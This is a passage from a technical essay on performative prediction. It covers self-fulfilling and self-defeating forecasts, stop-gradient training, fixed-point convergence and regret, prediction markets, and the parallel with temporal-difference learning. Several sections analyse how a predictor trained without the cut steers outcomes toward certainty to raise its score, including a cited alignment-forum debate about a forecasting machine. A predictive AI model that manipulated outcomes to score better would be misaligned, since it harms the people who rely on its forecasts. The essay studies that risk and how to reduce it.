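where η is the step size. For the newspaper, even with tiny steps, this covers only maps whose slope stays under one half. It would be natural to conclude that gradient descent is the more fragile procedure, but for forecasts that defeat themselves it is the sturdier one.

### A forecast that defeats itself

Suppose a newspaper forecasts whether the coast road will jam on a holiday. A high forecast keeps drivers away and a low one draws them in, so that

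f(p) = 1.5 − 2p,

cut off at 0 and 1. Any forecast of 25% or less guarantees a jam, and any forecast of 75% or more guarantees a clear road. The only fixed point is 50%. The table follows four procedures that start from 60%, and it assumes that the newspaper observes the true probability after each forecast.

| Round | Full retraining | Half steps (s = 0.5) | Small steps (s = 0.1) | Average of all past results |
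|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 30% | 45% | 57% | 30% |
| 2 | 90% | 52.5% | 54.9% | 60% |
| 3 | 0% | 48.8% | 53.4% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 50.6% | 52.4% | 50% |
| 5 | 0% | 49.7% | 51.7% | 50% |

Full retraining sets the next forecast to the last observed frequency. The road jammed on 30% of the days with a forecast of 60%, so the newspaper prints 30%, which brings the drivers back. Each round doubles the forecast's distance from 50% and reverses its direction, until the forecast alternates between 0% and 100% and is completely wrong every day. A small step moves the forecast only part of the way toward the observed frequency and lets the drivers react before the next step. As the forecast falls from 60%, the true probability rises until the two meet at 50%.

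The average of all past results works for the same reason, since adding the t-th result moves the average only 1/t of the way towards it. Treutlein and Hudson analyse a related design by Stuart Armstrong, in which the forecaster minimizes its average loss over all its past outcomes. They prove that if its forecasts converge, the limit is a fixed point.

Let m be the slope of f at a fixed point. Close to that point, one step multiplies the distance from it by about

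1 + s(m − 1).

Training approaches the fixed point if this multiplier is between −1 and 1. Full retraining has s = 1, which makes the multiplier m, so it converges only if the slope m is between −1 and 1. With small enough steps, training converges for any slope below 1, even a steeply negative one. On the coast road m is −2, and any s below two-thirds works. If m is above 1, the multiplier is above 1 for every positive s, so no step size works. In the bank example m is 0.4 at the 10% forecast, 1.225 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%. Training can therefore settle at 10% or 90%, depending on where it starts, but moves away from 60%.

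Treutlein and Hudson prove this as a local convergence theorem for two outcomes. If the slope of f at a fixed point is below 1 and the expected-score curve G has positive curvature there, sufficiently small gradient steps that start close enough to the fixed point converge to it. For more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues require that f stretch small changes in the forecast by a factor of less than γ/β, where γ and β are now the least and greatest curvature of G at the fixed point. That limit is 1 under the quadratic rule, but under the logarithmic rule it depends on the forecast and is about 0.42 at a fixed point of 80%, 10% and 10%. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Like the sensitivity ε, it depends on the size of the public's reaction but not its direction, so it is as strict for self-defeating forecasts as for self-fulfilling ones.

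The advice to deploy lazily when influence is strong may not work in the coast road example. A lazy schedule that gathers enough data before each new deployment comes close to full retraining, which in this example cycles instead of settling on a forecast.

### Regret and prediction error

Whether the forecasts settle at one value is a separate question from whether they become accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues measure accuracy by regret, a standard measure in the theory of learning from a sequence of decisions. They compare the forecaster with an expert who sees each published forecast p_t and knows the resulting probability f(p_t), but not how the event will turn out. The expert's best report is f(p_t). Regret is the total score this expert would have earned on the same outcomes, minus the forecaster's total. It is sublinear if the regret per forecast tends to zero.

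Under the quadratic rule, the expected regret on one forecast is 2(p_t − f(p_t))², which is zero only if the forecast is accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for strictly proper rules, regret grows sublinearly exactly when the average prediction error tends to zero, provided that the scores have bounded variance and that f and the expected scores are continuous over the forecasts in use. The forecasts need not converge. A newspaper that kept switching between 10% and 90% for the bank would accumulate no regret, because both forecasts are accurate. Alternating between 0% and 100% for the coast road would add two points of regret a day.

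This definition of regret includes the stop-gradient, because the expert's reports are scored on the outcomes that the forecaster's reports produced. Jagadeesan and colleagues (2022) instead score each rival on the outcomes that its own reports would have produced, and under that definition only forecasters that approach the performative optimum have sublinear regret. The result also depends on what the expert knows. An expert who knew every outcome in advance would always report certainty and, under a rule that treats the outcomes alike, always earn the same score. Minimizing regret against such an expert would mean maximizing the raw score, which again leads to the performative optimum.

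### Markets with small traders

A prediction market can weaken the incentive to influence outcomes without any stop-gradient. In the model of Oesterheld and colleagues, trader n holds a share w_n of the capital and reports a probability p_n. The market forecast p̂ is the average of the reports, weighted by capital. The event then happens with probability f(p̂), and each trader gets a proper score for its own report. If trader n reports its best response to the others under the quadratic rule, and that response is neither 0% nor 100%, then

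p_n − f(p̂) = w_n(p_n − ½)f′(p̂).

This is the error formula for the newspaper trained without the cut, multiplied by the trader's share. A trader with all the capital is in that newspaper's position. A trader with 1% of it can barely move the price, so accuracy is nearly all that matters. If a hundred equal traders forecast the bank run, one equilibrium is near the lowest fixed point. There, the market announces a risk of about 9.7% and the true risk is about 9.9%. At its lower optimum, the newspaper announces 3.1% and the true risk is 8.2%.

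If one trader is large, the small traders still report close to the true probability, but the market forecast may be wrong. Readers might then be better off consulting a small trader than the market price. But if most readers did so, the price would no longer drive the event, and the model would no longer apply. The result also assumes that all traders know f and report once, simultaneously. Oesterheld and colleagues do not examine when an equilibrium exists.

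### Doing without weak influence

Most convergence theorems before 2025 required the model's influence to be weak and to vary smoothly with the model, so they don't cover strong reactions or thresholds. Farina and Perdomo report a 2026 result by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding even one stable model is PPAD-complete when εβ/γ exceeds 1 by a fixed margin, even if the loss is smooth and strongly convex. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, often by a fixed-point argument, and nobody knows an efficient method for the hardest of them, which are called PPAD-complete. The difficulty appears when a model has many weights. For one forecast of one yes-or-no event, the newspaper can find a fixed point by repeated halving if f is continuous. It prints 50%, sees whether the event happens more or less often than that, and continues in the half that must contain a fixed point.

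Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by having the developers keep all the models that training has produced and pick one at random for each prediction. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture generates. They prove that the mixture of all the models from T rounds of a no-regret algorithm is stable up to an error equal to the algorithm's regret divided by T. This holds however the public reacts, even if it reacts abruptly. The proof is short because no-regret algorithms already come with guarantees against an opponent who sees each model and then chooses the data, and a public that reacts to the deployed model can do no more harm than that opponent.

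Online gradient descent is such an algorithm. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T for convex losses with bounded gradients, and to log T/T for strongly convex losses. Retraining on all past data also achieves the log T/T rate when the loss is strongly convex. These guarantees do not cover retraining on the latest batch alone, which is consistent with its behaviour on the coast road.

"No regret" has a weaker meaning here than in the theorem of Oesterheld and colleagues, since the rival is now one fixed model chosen with hindsight. In the Covid example, suppose the forecaster starts at 0% and afterwards reports the share of past occasions on which a wave came. Its forecasts run 0%, 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60%, 50%, 57% and so on, approaching 50%. A wave follows each forecast of 50%, and none follows the forecasts above it. In the long run a wave comes half the time, and no constant forecast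 would have done better than 50%, so the mixture is stable. Yet every forecast misses the true probability, which is always zero or one, by about 50 points or more. Someone who knew the officials' threshold could have predicted every wave. A stable mixture is right only on average, so it gives readers much less than a fixed point does.

Perdomo reaches a similar result through calibration, the requirement that events forecast at 30% happen 30% of the time. The setting is narrower because forecasts may change outcomes but not the features on which the forecasts depend. However the public reacts, an efficient algorithm always finds a randomized predictor that is nearly calibrated, both overall and for many subgroups at once. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. This answers Morgenstern constructively, but like the shop's stable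 stock, a perfectly calibrated predictor can be the worst one available, in this case by squared error. Suppose a forecast of p makes the event happen with probability f(p) = 0.5 + 0.9(p − 0.5). The only accurate forecast is then 50%, and every other forecast has a lower expected squared error.

Deployments are often scarcer than data. A large platform may gather hundreds of thousands of data points a day but change its model only a few dozen times a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) therefore measure efficiency by the number of deployments. For a convex loss and a model with d weights, their algorithm finds a mixture of models that is stable to within ε′ after roughly d·log(1/ε′) deployments, each of which rules out part of the space of possible models. The number of deployments that earlier methods needed grows as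 a power of 1/ε′. When the required accuracy is high, no algorithm can do much better for every possible public response. They also show that if εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the weights of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model. Unlike retraining, this method does not slow down as εβ/γ approaches 1. The number of deployments still grows with the number of weights, so the method suits small models better than large neural networks.

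### Memory, rivals and neural networks

The original theorem assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. This assumption fails on a music platform, because listeners' tastes reflect years of recommendations. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj studied such cases in 2022, using a rule under which the data move part of the way in each round towards the distribution that the current model would eventually produce. They still had to assume that the model's influence is weak and smooth. The no-regret argument of Farina and Perdomo works for any dependence on the past, but it gives only the weaker guarantee that the sequence of models does about as well on the data that appeared as any one fixed model would have.

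The argument also covers several forecasters whose models jointly shape the data, such as competing navigation apps. An earlier theorem by Narang and colleagues required the sum of the squares of all the forecasters' ratios ε_iβ_i/γ_i to be below 1, a condition that gets harder to satisfy with each new competitor. The newer result only requires each forecaster to run a no-regret algorithm on its own losses.

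A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the convexity assumption fails, and very different weights can compute the same predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) therefore states its assumptions in terms of predictions instead of weights. It assumes that similar predictions lead to similar data, and shows that repeated retraining with squared error then converges to a classifier that is the best possible on the data it induces. The proof also requires the data to change only weakly with the predictions, the class of networks to be large enough to come close to the best predictor, and each round of training to find the best network in that class.

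*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that retraining on data from earlier deployments as well as the latest relaxes the limit on influence. With data from the last two deployments, the proof holds for influence up to about 15% above the old limit. The guarantee is strongest with two deployments, no better than the old one with five, and worse with more. On a road with a slope of −1.5, retraining on the latest results alone would cycle, while retraining on the average of the last two would settle. With a slope above 1, the extra data would not help.

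A version of this loop also arises when developers train language models on text that earlier models wrote. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) relates its results on such retraining to the older stability theorems. It also notes that the model can lose some of the variety in the original text, so convergence alone doesn't show that retraining has gone well. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that, for non-convex losses in general, stochastic training reaches models where the gradient, computed with the data held fixed, is small but not necessarily zero, which is a weaker guarantee than stability.

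## Which of several self-consistent forecasts training reaches

Most convergence theorems don't address which fixed point training reaches, because their assumptions allow only one. For example, Kehrenberg and colleagues' theorem on retraining from an arbitrary first model requires influence weak enough to leave a single stable point. But in the bank run, training can settle at either of two forecasts, 10% or 90%.

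Training moves forecasts away from the third fixed point, 60%. Any forecast between 10% and 60% makes the actual probability of a run lower than the forecast, so the next update lowers the forecast. Between 60% and 90%, the actual probability is higher than the forecast, so the next update raises it. Training therefore converges to 10% from starting forecasts below 60%, and to 90% from those above 60%.

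The table follows two newspapers under full retraining, assuming that each observes the true probability after every round.

| Round | First forecast 59% | First forecast 61% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 61% |
| 5 | 57.2% | 62.7% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 67.0% |
| 15 | 36.7% | 75.9% |
| 20 | 13.5% | 85.8% |

After five rounds the two papers still look alike. After twenty they are 72 points apart, and both are close to accurate.

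Training ends at 60% only if it starts at exactly 60% and nothing disturbs it. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves a general version of this for self-consistency training, which rewards a model when its answers agree with one another. The paper shows that the set of starting points that lead to an unstable equilibrium of this kind has zero volume.

Without noise, the step size affects only how fast the newspaper reaches a self-consistent forecast. The boundary stays at 60% for any step up to about 7.4 times a full retraining step. In other systems, the step size can move the boundary. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) finds that when learners play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a learning rate below 1 can enlarge the basin of one equilibrium if the players care enough about the future and rarely explore.

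### Early data and luck

The first forecast comes from the data the developers had before publication. If 40% of the banks in their archive suffered runs, the newspaper's forecast starts at 40% and ends at 10%. If they collected the archive in crisis years and the figure is 70%, the forecast ends at 90%. The archive therefore determines which forecast training reaches, even though it contains no information about how depositors react to forecasts.

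After publication the newspaper sees single outcomes instead of probabilities, so luck also affects which forecast it reaches. Suppose it always prints the share of past cases, archive included, in which a run occurred. Probability theorists have studied this process as an urn. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* describes Pólya's original version, in which an urn starts with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. The share of red balls converges to a random limit.

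In the newspaper's urn, by contrast, the chance of adding a "run" ball is f evaluated at the current share. *On some generalized reinforced random walks on integers* (2008) restates the main theorem for such urns, which says that the share converges to a stable fixed point of f and that each stable fixed point has a positive probability of being the limit. *Large deviations for Generalized Polya Urns with arbitrary urn function* (2014) adds that a point where f crosses the diagonal from below to above is never a limit, so the share never converges to 60%.

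The theorem doesn't give the probabilities, but a linear approximation near 60% does. If the newspaper has n past cases and its share of runs is 60% plus x, it ends at 90% with probability of about

Φ(2.46·x·√n),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. With 100 past cases, 55 of them runs, the chance of ending at 90% is about 11%, although the starting forecast lies in the basin of 10%. With 400 cases and the same share, it is 0.7%. The earliest outcomes matter most. The first 100 outcomes after an archive of 100 account for almost two-thirds of the variance that luck contributes.

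If the step size stays constant, the newspaper's forecast never settles for good. With a step of s = 0.1, four surviving banks in a row take the forecast from 90% to 59%, and eight bank runs in a row take it from 10% to 61%. The first sequence has a probability of about 1 in 700 and the second about 1 in 23,000. Less regular sequences can also cross the boundary. With s = 0.02, a standard approximation for rare crossings gives rough waiting times of some tens of thousands of forecasts to leave 90% and about ten million to leave 10%. In the long run, the forecast is therefore near 10% nearly all the time.

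This preference comes from the shape of f between the two forecasts. The basin of 10% is wider, and the updates inside it lead back to 10% more strongly. A higher score can't explain the preference, since both forecasts score 0.820 under the quadratic rule.

### Does the cut leave the choice unoptimized?

Oesterheld and colleagues argue that, under stop-gradient training, the fixed point reached depends on contingent facts such as the starting model, and that the predictor does not optimize it for any goal. This is correct for single updates, because each update depends on the current forecast and what happened after it, not on the scores at other fixed points.

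Suppose that depositors reacted differently to forecasts above 60%, so that the upper fixed point moved to 100%, where the forecast would earn a perfect score. A newspaper that started at 50% would still go to 10%, because its updates would never depend on f above 60%. Under the original f, a newspaper that starts at 55% reaches an honest forecast of 10% with the stop-gradient and a forecast of 100% without it.

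A score-maximizer that chose only among accurate forecasts would pick one at the edge of the set, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove this for any number of outcomes. Stop-gradient training can settle on a forecast in the middle of the set if that forecast is stable.

Training that doesn't compare self-consistent forecasts could still tend toward particular ones. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) argued that an imaginary forecasting machine from a story by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default, because it would need extra machinery to search for forecasts that stay accurate once published. Demski replied in the comments with the example of someone who often does what the machine predicts and keeps asking it what they will do next. The predictions make this person's behaviour slightly more regular, the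 machine learns the more regular pattern, and its next predictions make the behaviour more regular still. Demski argued that the two together effectively carry out an optimization, even though neither is searching for a fixed point.

### A small model of the drift

Suppose an app forecasts each morning the probability p that a commuter will cycle to work instead of taking the bus. Without the forecast, she would cycle on half of all days, but on a share w of days she lets it guide her. Whether the forecast and her cycling rate drift together depends on how she uses the forecast.

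If she follows it literally, cycling with probability p on those days, then

f(p) = (1 − w)/2 + wp.

The slope is w, and the only fixed point is 50%, her own habit. Even if she defers to the app on 90% of days, training brings the forecast back to 50%, and she becomes no more predictable.

Suppose instead that she treats the forecast as a suggestion and leans towards whatever it says is more likely. As a simple version, let her square the odds: when the app says 75%, which is odds of 3 to 1, she cycles with odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. Then

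f(p) = ½ + w(p − ½)/(½ + 2(p − ½)²).

The slope at 50% is now 2w. If w is below one half, 50% is still the only fixed point. If w is above one half, 50% becomes unstable, and two stable fixed points appear at ½ ± √((w − ½)/2).

| Share of days guided by the app | Stable forecasts | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 60% | 27.6% and 72.4% | 0.6 |
| 80% | 11.3% and 88.7% | 0.8 |
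| 100% | 0% and 100% | 1 |

This is Demski's drift. The commuter becomes more predictable and the app's score rises, even though each update only moves the forecast towards the observed frequency. The stop-gradient can't prevent this, because it leaves in place the accuracy term, which moves the forecast away from 50%. The drift occurs when, near her usual behaviour, a one-point change in the forecast changes her behaviour by more than one point.

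The drift can also reverse her habit. Suppose she would cycle on 60% of days if left alone, and the app guides her on 80% of days. The stable forecasts are then about 14% and 91%, with the boundary between them near 47%. If the app starts from a week in which she happened to cycle on three days out of seven, or 43%, its forecast and her cycling rate both fall to about 14%.

Sampling noise can cause a second kind of drift, which needs no amplification. Suppose her probability of acting equals the forecast every day, so that f(p) = p. Every forecast is then a fixed point, and the average update is zero everywhere. But each outcome still moves the forecast by a step s towards 0 or 1, and the expected value of p(1 − p), which measures the event's uncertainty, shrinks by a factor of 1 − s² each day. With s = 0.1 it halves in 69 days. The forecast wanders until it settles at 0% or 100%, where her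 behaviour always matches it. If it started at 50%, each end is equally likely.

With steps that shrink as 1/t, the process is Pólya's urn, and the forecast usually settles somewhere between 0% and 100%. The drift toward those extremes also weakens if she sometimes ignores the app, though how much depends on the step size. With s = 0.1, if she ignores it on 5% of days, the forecast still varies widely around 50%, with a standard deviation of about 36 percentage points.

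Vanessa Kosoy gave another example in the same discussion. A machine announces either A or B, drawing at random from its current probabilities. If it announces A, A happens 99% of the time. If it announces B, B always happens. She argued that the machine would end up announcing B every time. If p is the probability of A, then f(p) = 0.99p, and the only fixed point is zero. This result depends on the slight difference in reliability between the two announcements. If B also failed 1% of the time, the fixed point would be 50%.

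The drift in her example can be extremely slow. Under full retraining, p halves in 69 rounds, but a machine that averages over all past outcomes needs about 10³⁰ times as much data as it already has to halve p. So a limit theorem can describe a drift that is too slow for anyone to observe.

Training with a stop-gradient doesn't always drift towards predictable outcomes. If a one-point change in the forecast changes what people do by less than a point, training returns to what they would do anyway, even if that is a 50/50 split. On the coast road, where drivers avoid predicted jams, small updates lead to a 50% chance of a jam, the least predictable outcome possible.

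### Why self-consistency doesn't make a forecast good

A newspaper that prints a 90% chance of a bank run sees a run nine times out of ten, so an auditor who compared its forecasts with outcomes would find nothing wrong. The auditor would need to know how depositors respond to other forecasts to discover that one of them would have saved most of the banks.

A self-consistent forecast can also be far from what would have happened without any forecast. Suppose a festival would attract 5,000 people if nobody predicted its attendance. The organisers publish a prediction each year, and because some people stay away when they expect a crowd, attendance is always 10% below the prediction. The only self-consistent prediction is zero. If the organisers first predict 5,000 and then publish the previous year's attendance each time, fewer than 2,400 people come by the seventh retraining. If people instead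 like crowds and attendance is 10% above the prediction, the festival reaches its capacity of 10,000 by the eighth retraining. In both cases, the attendance expected without a forecast affects only the starting point.

More generally, suppose an event would have probability u without a forecast, and that publishing p changes this to u + m(p − u) + c. Here m measures how closely people follow the forecast, and c is a small constant push, for example because bad news spreads faster than good. The fixed point is

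p* = u + c/(1 − m).

If m is 0.95, a push of one percentage point moves the self-consistent forecast 20 points away from u. When a forecaster has a lot of influence, small quirks in how people react can affect the forecast more than the facts about the event do.

The forecasts in these examples are single numbers, which limits how much they can change. A written forecast can change more. A paragraph on a town's future might predict that a new rail line will turn it into a commuter suburb, and developers who read it might buy land, lobby for the line and get it built. A paragraph that predicted slow decline could also come true. A more detailed forecast may have more self-consistent answers, and the people who asked for it are less able to foresee them all.

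### The case for an unoptimized choice

Treutlein and Hudson accept that a predictor trained with the cut can bring about bad outcomes, and say that the safest predictors would forecast only things they cannot influence. Among predictors that have influence, they prefer those trained with the cut because their forecasts match what they expect, so people can base decisions on them. They also prefer them because they don't choose a fixed point to serve a goal, which might be a bad one.

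The second reason is strongest where the predictor's goal would be a high score. It would then push the outcome of every question in the same direction, towards certainty, and look for unusual answers that achieve this. If the choice of forecast instead depends on starting points and luck, it has no consistent direction, so its effects on different questions are less likely to add up.

But Treutlein and Hudson say this safety requires either a single fixed point that is safe, or several of which a randomly chosen one is probably safe. The second condition gets harder to meet as the number of questions grows. If 1% of the fixed points that training reaches are harmful, a predictor that answers 100 independent questions has a 63% chance of reaching at least one of them. The choice also isn't really random, since newspapers that start from the same crisis-year archive would all end at 90%.

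A single safe fixed point avoids this problem, and a small change may be enough to produce one. Suppose that 4% of the time nobody notices the newspaper's forecast, and that an unnoticed forecast leaves the risk of a run at 8%. The probability after publication is then 0.96·f(p) + 0.04·8%, which has only one fixed point, at about 9.9%. The fixed points at 60% and 90% disappear because f lies at most about 2.2 points above the diagonal between them, so a slight downward shift removes both crossings. But the remaining fixed point is safe only because the risk is low when the forecast goes unnoticed. If that risk were 85%, and 10% of forecasts went unnoticed, the only fixed point would be about 89%.

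### Reducing the influence of the starting point

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* develops a similar idea for whole models. It assumes that outcomes have a component that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video. The time people spend watching the video is α times its quality plus β times the platform's own prediction, because the platform shows videos more prominently when it expects people to watch them. If β is above 1, ordinary retraining diverges from its fixed point. With a penalty of strength δ on large predictions, retraining converges from any starting point if β is below 1 + δ.

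But the predictions are inaccurate. With α = 1, β = 1.5 and δ = 3, they settle at 0.4 times the quality, while the actual viewing time is 1.6 times the quality. The platform ranks its videos correctly but underestimates viewing time by a factor of four. That may be acceptable for a recommender, which needs only the ranking, but not for a newspaper whose readers rely on the number.

The same paper considers language models that developers retrain on a mixture of real text and the latest model's own output. If all the text comes from the model, retraining doesn't change the model on average, so the first model's errors remain. If 10% of the text in each round is new and real, the first model's error falls to a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. If developers instead keep all the old text and each addition is 10% real, the same reduction takes on the order of ten billion rounds. The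 starting point can therefore determine the model's behaviour for as long as anyone uses the model, even when it has no effect on the limit.

Developers can remove the dependence on the starting point by encouraging more exploration during training. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* studies a model that chooses among several possible answers, where a parameter c sets how strongly training encourages exploration. Suppose there are four answers, c is 0.3, and the model initially favours one answer and spreads the rest of its probability evenly. If the favoured answer starts below about 34%, training returns the model to an even spread. If it starts higher, the model settles on giving that answer about 66% of the time. With four answers and c above one third, the even spread is the only equilibrium.

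*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) describes a way to steer learners towards a chosen equilibrium. The method adds a correction to each learner's update that accounts for how the other learners are learning. If the correction points towards the chosen equilibrium when the learners are near it, the proof guarantees convergence from a larger region. For a newspaper, the counterpart would be an update that took depositors' reactions into account to reach a forecast of 10% instead of 90%. This would restore some of the influence that the stop-gradient removes, and somebody would have to decide which outcome to aim for. Developers who want to make that decision openly could leave the predictor's training unchanged and have audited code choose among the self-consistent forecasts at deployment.

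## Temporal-difference learning, where the same cut is standard practice

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems on rewards, have used the cut for decades to train value functions. A value function predicts how much reward will follow from a given situation. Its training target depends partly on its own later prediction, so changing the weights changes both the prediction and the target, much as a newspaper's forecast affects what depositors do. The usual algorithm ignores the change in the target, and its long record shows the benefits and drawbacks of doing so.

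### Learning a guess from a later guess

A value function v(s) gives the expected total reward after state s, with later rewards counting for less. Each further step into the future multiplies a reward by a discount factor d between 0 and 1:

v(s) = the expected value of r₁ + d·r₂ + d²·r₃ + …

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, give the example of a company's net present value. The state is the current condition of the business, and the rewards are its future cash flows. If the discount factor d is 0.9, a company that will earn 10 every year forever has a value of 100.

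A learner could wait for all the cash to arrive and compare the total with its estimate, but a company may run for a century. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1988, relies on the fact that today's value equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

v(s) = the expected value of r + d·v(s′).

This is the Bellman equation. Suppose the learner values the company at 100, then sees it earn 10 and move into a condition that the learner values at 110. The target for the first estimate is now 10 + 0.9 × 110 = 109. The difference of 9 is the TD error, and the learner raises its first estimate part of the way to 109. Researchers call this bootstrapping because the target contains one of the learner's own estimates.

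### The update with and without the cut

Let v(s; w) be the estimate that a model with weights w gives for state s. The TD error is

δ = r + d·v(s′; w) − v(s; w),

and the natural loss is ½δ². The weights appear in it twice, once in the estimate and once in the target. Gradient descent through both gives the update

w ← w + α·δ·(∇v(s; w) − d·∇v(s′; w)),

where α is the step size and ∇ stands for the slopes with respect to the weights. A stop-gradient around the target, r + d·v(s′; w), removes the second term:

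w ← w + α·δ·∇v(s; w).

This is TD(0), the simplest form of TD learning. The three-weight example in the JAX tutorial was one step of it. Researchers call TD(0) a semi-gradient method and the first update the residual gradient. In the company example, the residual gradient raises the estimate of 100 and lowers the later estimate of 110, although the year's earnings were not evidence that 110 was too high.

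The semi-gradient is generally not the gradient of any loss. If it were, changing one weight would affect the update of a second weight as much as changing the second affects the update of the first. But when each state has its own weight, the estimate of a later state affects the update of an earlier one, and not the other way round.

### The A-split example

The standard illustration has three states. Every episode starts in A and moves to B or C with equal probability and no reward. The episode then ends, with a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C. Rewards are not discounted, and the learner keeps a separate value estimate for each state. The true values are therefore 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

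With the cut, the learner finds the correct values. The target for B is always 1 and the target for C is always 0. The target for A is the estimate for B half the time and the estimate for C the other half, so it averages 0.5.

Without the cut, the learner minimizes the squared TD error over the whole episode. If a, b and c are its three estimates, that error is on average

½[(b − a)² + (1 − b)²] + ½[(c − a)² + c²].

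Setting the slopes to zero gives a = (b + c)/2, b = (1 + a)/2 and c = a/2, so the value of A is 0.5, B is 0.75 and C is 0.25.

| | A | B | C | Squared error, first step | Squared error, second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the cut | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Without the cut | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

The learner without the cut has half the total error, but its values for B and C are wrong because it shifts later predictions to reduce the error on earlier ones. For example, B always gives a reward of 1, but the learner estimates its value at 0.75, which reduces the error on the move from A to B.

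The squared TD error splits in the same way as the quadratic score of a forecast. For any state, its average is the squared distance between the estimate and the average target, plus the variance of the target. At A that variance is (b − c)²/4, which is 0.25 at the true values and 0.0625 at the distorted ones. Without the cut, the learner makes its own next estimate more predictable by moving its estimates for B and C closer together, though the rewards don't change. This is similar to how the newspaper without the cut makes bank runs more predictable.

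### Two samples of the next state

Squaring the average TD error at each state, instead of averaging the squared errors, would remove the variance from the loss while keeping the full gradient. This gives the Bellman error, which is zero at the true values in the A-split example, so minimizing it would recover them.

The gradient of the Bellman error at a state is hard to estimate from data because it is a product of two averages over next states, E[δ]·E[∇δ], and a single transition supplies only one next state. If the learner uses that next state for both factors, it estimates E[δ·∇δ], which is the gradient of the squared TD error again.

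At the true values, when A leads to B, the TD error at A is 0.5 and its slope with respect to b is 1, so their product is 0.5. When A leads to C, the slope and the product are both 0. The average product is 0.25, so the learner lowers b. But the average TD error at A is zero, so the correct product is zero and b should not change.

Two independent draws of the next state, one for each factor, remove the bias. A simulator can return to A and draw again, but a company can't repeat a year. If every state has only one possible successor, the two draws always agree, so one is enough.

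The semi-gradient avoids this problem. Its update is δ·∇v(s; w), and ∇v(s; w) doesn't depend on the next state, so one transition gives an unbiased estimate. The cut helps the newspaper in the same way, since a single outcome is enough to estimate its accuracy term but not its influence term.

Even with unlimited data, a learner may be unable to determine which values minimize the Bellman error. Suppose episodes start in A₁ or A₂ with equal probability, A₁ always leads to B, and A₂ always leads to C. If the learner cannot tell A₁ from A₂, its data look exactly like those of the A-split example. But each state now has a single successor, so the Bellman error equals the squared TD error, and minimizing it gives B and C values of 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 1 and 0. The two processes therefore have different minima, and the learner cannot tell from its data which process it is in.

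Residual-gradient learning also tends to be much slower. However, *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that residual-gradient learning converges to a local minimum under mild conditions, while most semi-gradient algorithms lack this guarantee. Semi-gradient methods nevertheless produced the field's best-known successes, including DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games at a human level.

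### Where learning settles when states share weights

Real problems have far more states than a learner has weights. The simplest way to share weights is a linear value function, v(s; w) = x(s)·w, where x(s) is a list of numbers, called features, that describes the state. Define

M = E[x(s)x(s)ᵀ], N = E[x(s)x(s′)ᵀ], h = E[r·x(s)].

The average TD(0) update is then

w ← w + α(h − (M − dN)w),

and it stops changing the weights at

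w* = (M − dN)⁻¹h.

This is the TD fixed point. Written out, the condition for it is

E[x(s)·(r + d·x(s′)·w* − x(s)·w*)] = 0,

which is the condition for a least-squares fit to the targets r + d·x(s′)·w*. So w* is the best fit to the targets that w* itself produces, with those targets held fixed. That is the definition of a performatively stable model, with the learner's own later estimates in place of the public. The residual gradient looks for the counterpart of the performative optimum, the weights with the lowest error when the movement of the targets counts.

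In terms of value functions, the fixed point solves the projected Bellman equation,

v = ΠBv.

The operator B replaces each state's value with the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The result usually lies outside the set of functions the features can express. The projection Π then picks the closest function in that set, weighting the squared difference at each state by how often the process visits it.

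*A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping* (van der Werf, Rozada and Marques, 2026) includes a simulated example that can be solved by hand. A process has two states with rewards 0 and 0.1, and it stays in its current state 95% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.2, the true values are about 0.002 and 0.123. The learner has one weight, and the features are 1 and 1.2, so it must value the second state at 1.2 times the first. TD learning settles at a weight of 0.0615, while the weight that best fits the true values is 0.0614. Both weights fit poorly because of the features, and the cut adds almost nothing to the error.

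In their central theorem, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that TD learning converges in this linear case, with probability one, to the unique solution of the projected Bellman equation. The theorem requires the learner to observe states in the order the process visits them, which is called on-policy learning. It also requires that the features not be redundant and that the step sizes shrink, with an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares.

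The theorem also limits the error. Let distance be the root-mean-square difference between two value functions, weighted by how often the process visits each state. The distance from the TD solution to the true values is at most

(1 − λd)/(1 − d)

times the smallest distance that the features allow. The parameter λ runs from 0 to 1 and sets how far the learner relies on actual rewards instead of its own next estimate. For TD(0), λ is 0 and the factor is 1/(1 − d), which is 10 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 for one of 0.99. A footnote credits V. Papavassiliou with a better bound, which for TD(0) comes to 1/√(1 − d²), or about 2.3 and 7.1. When λ is 1 the learner uses only actual rewards, and the factor is 1.

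The proof uses a contraction, as Banach's theorem does. B shrinks the distance between any two value functions by at least the factor d, and Π never increases it. Both hold for the distance that weights states by their visiting frequencies. If the learner samples states in other proportions, Π can increase the distance by more than B shrinks it.

### Divergence

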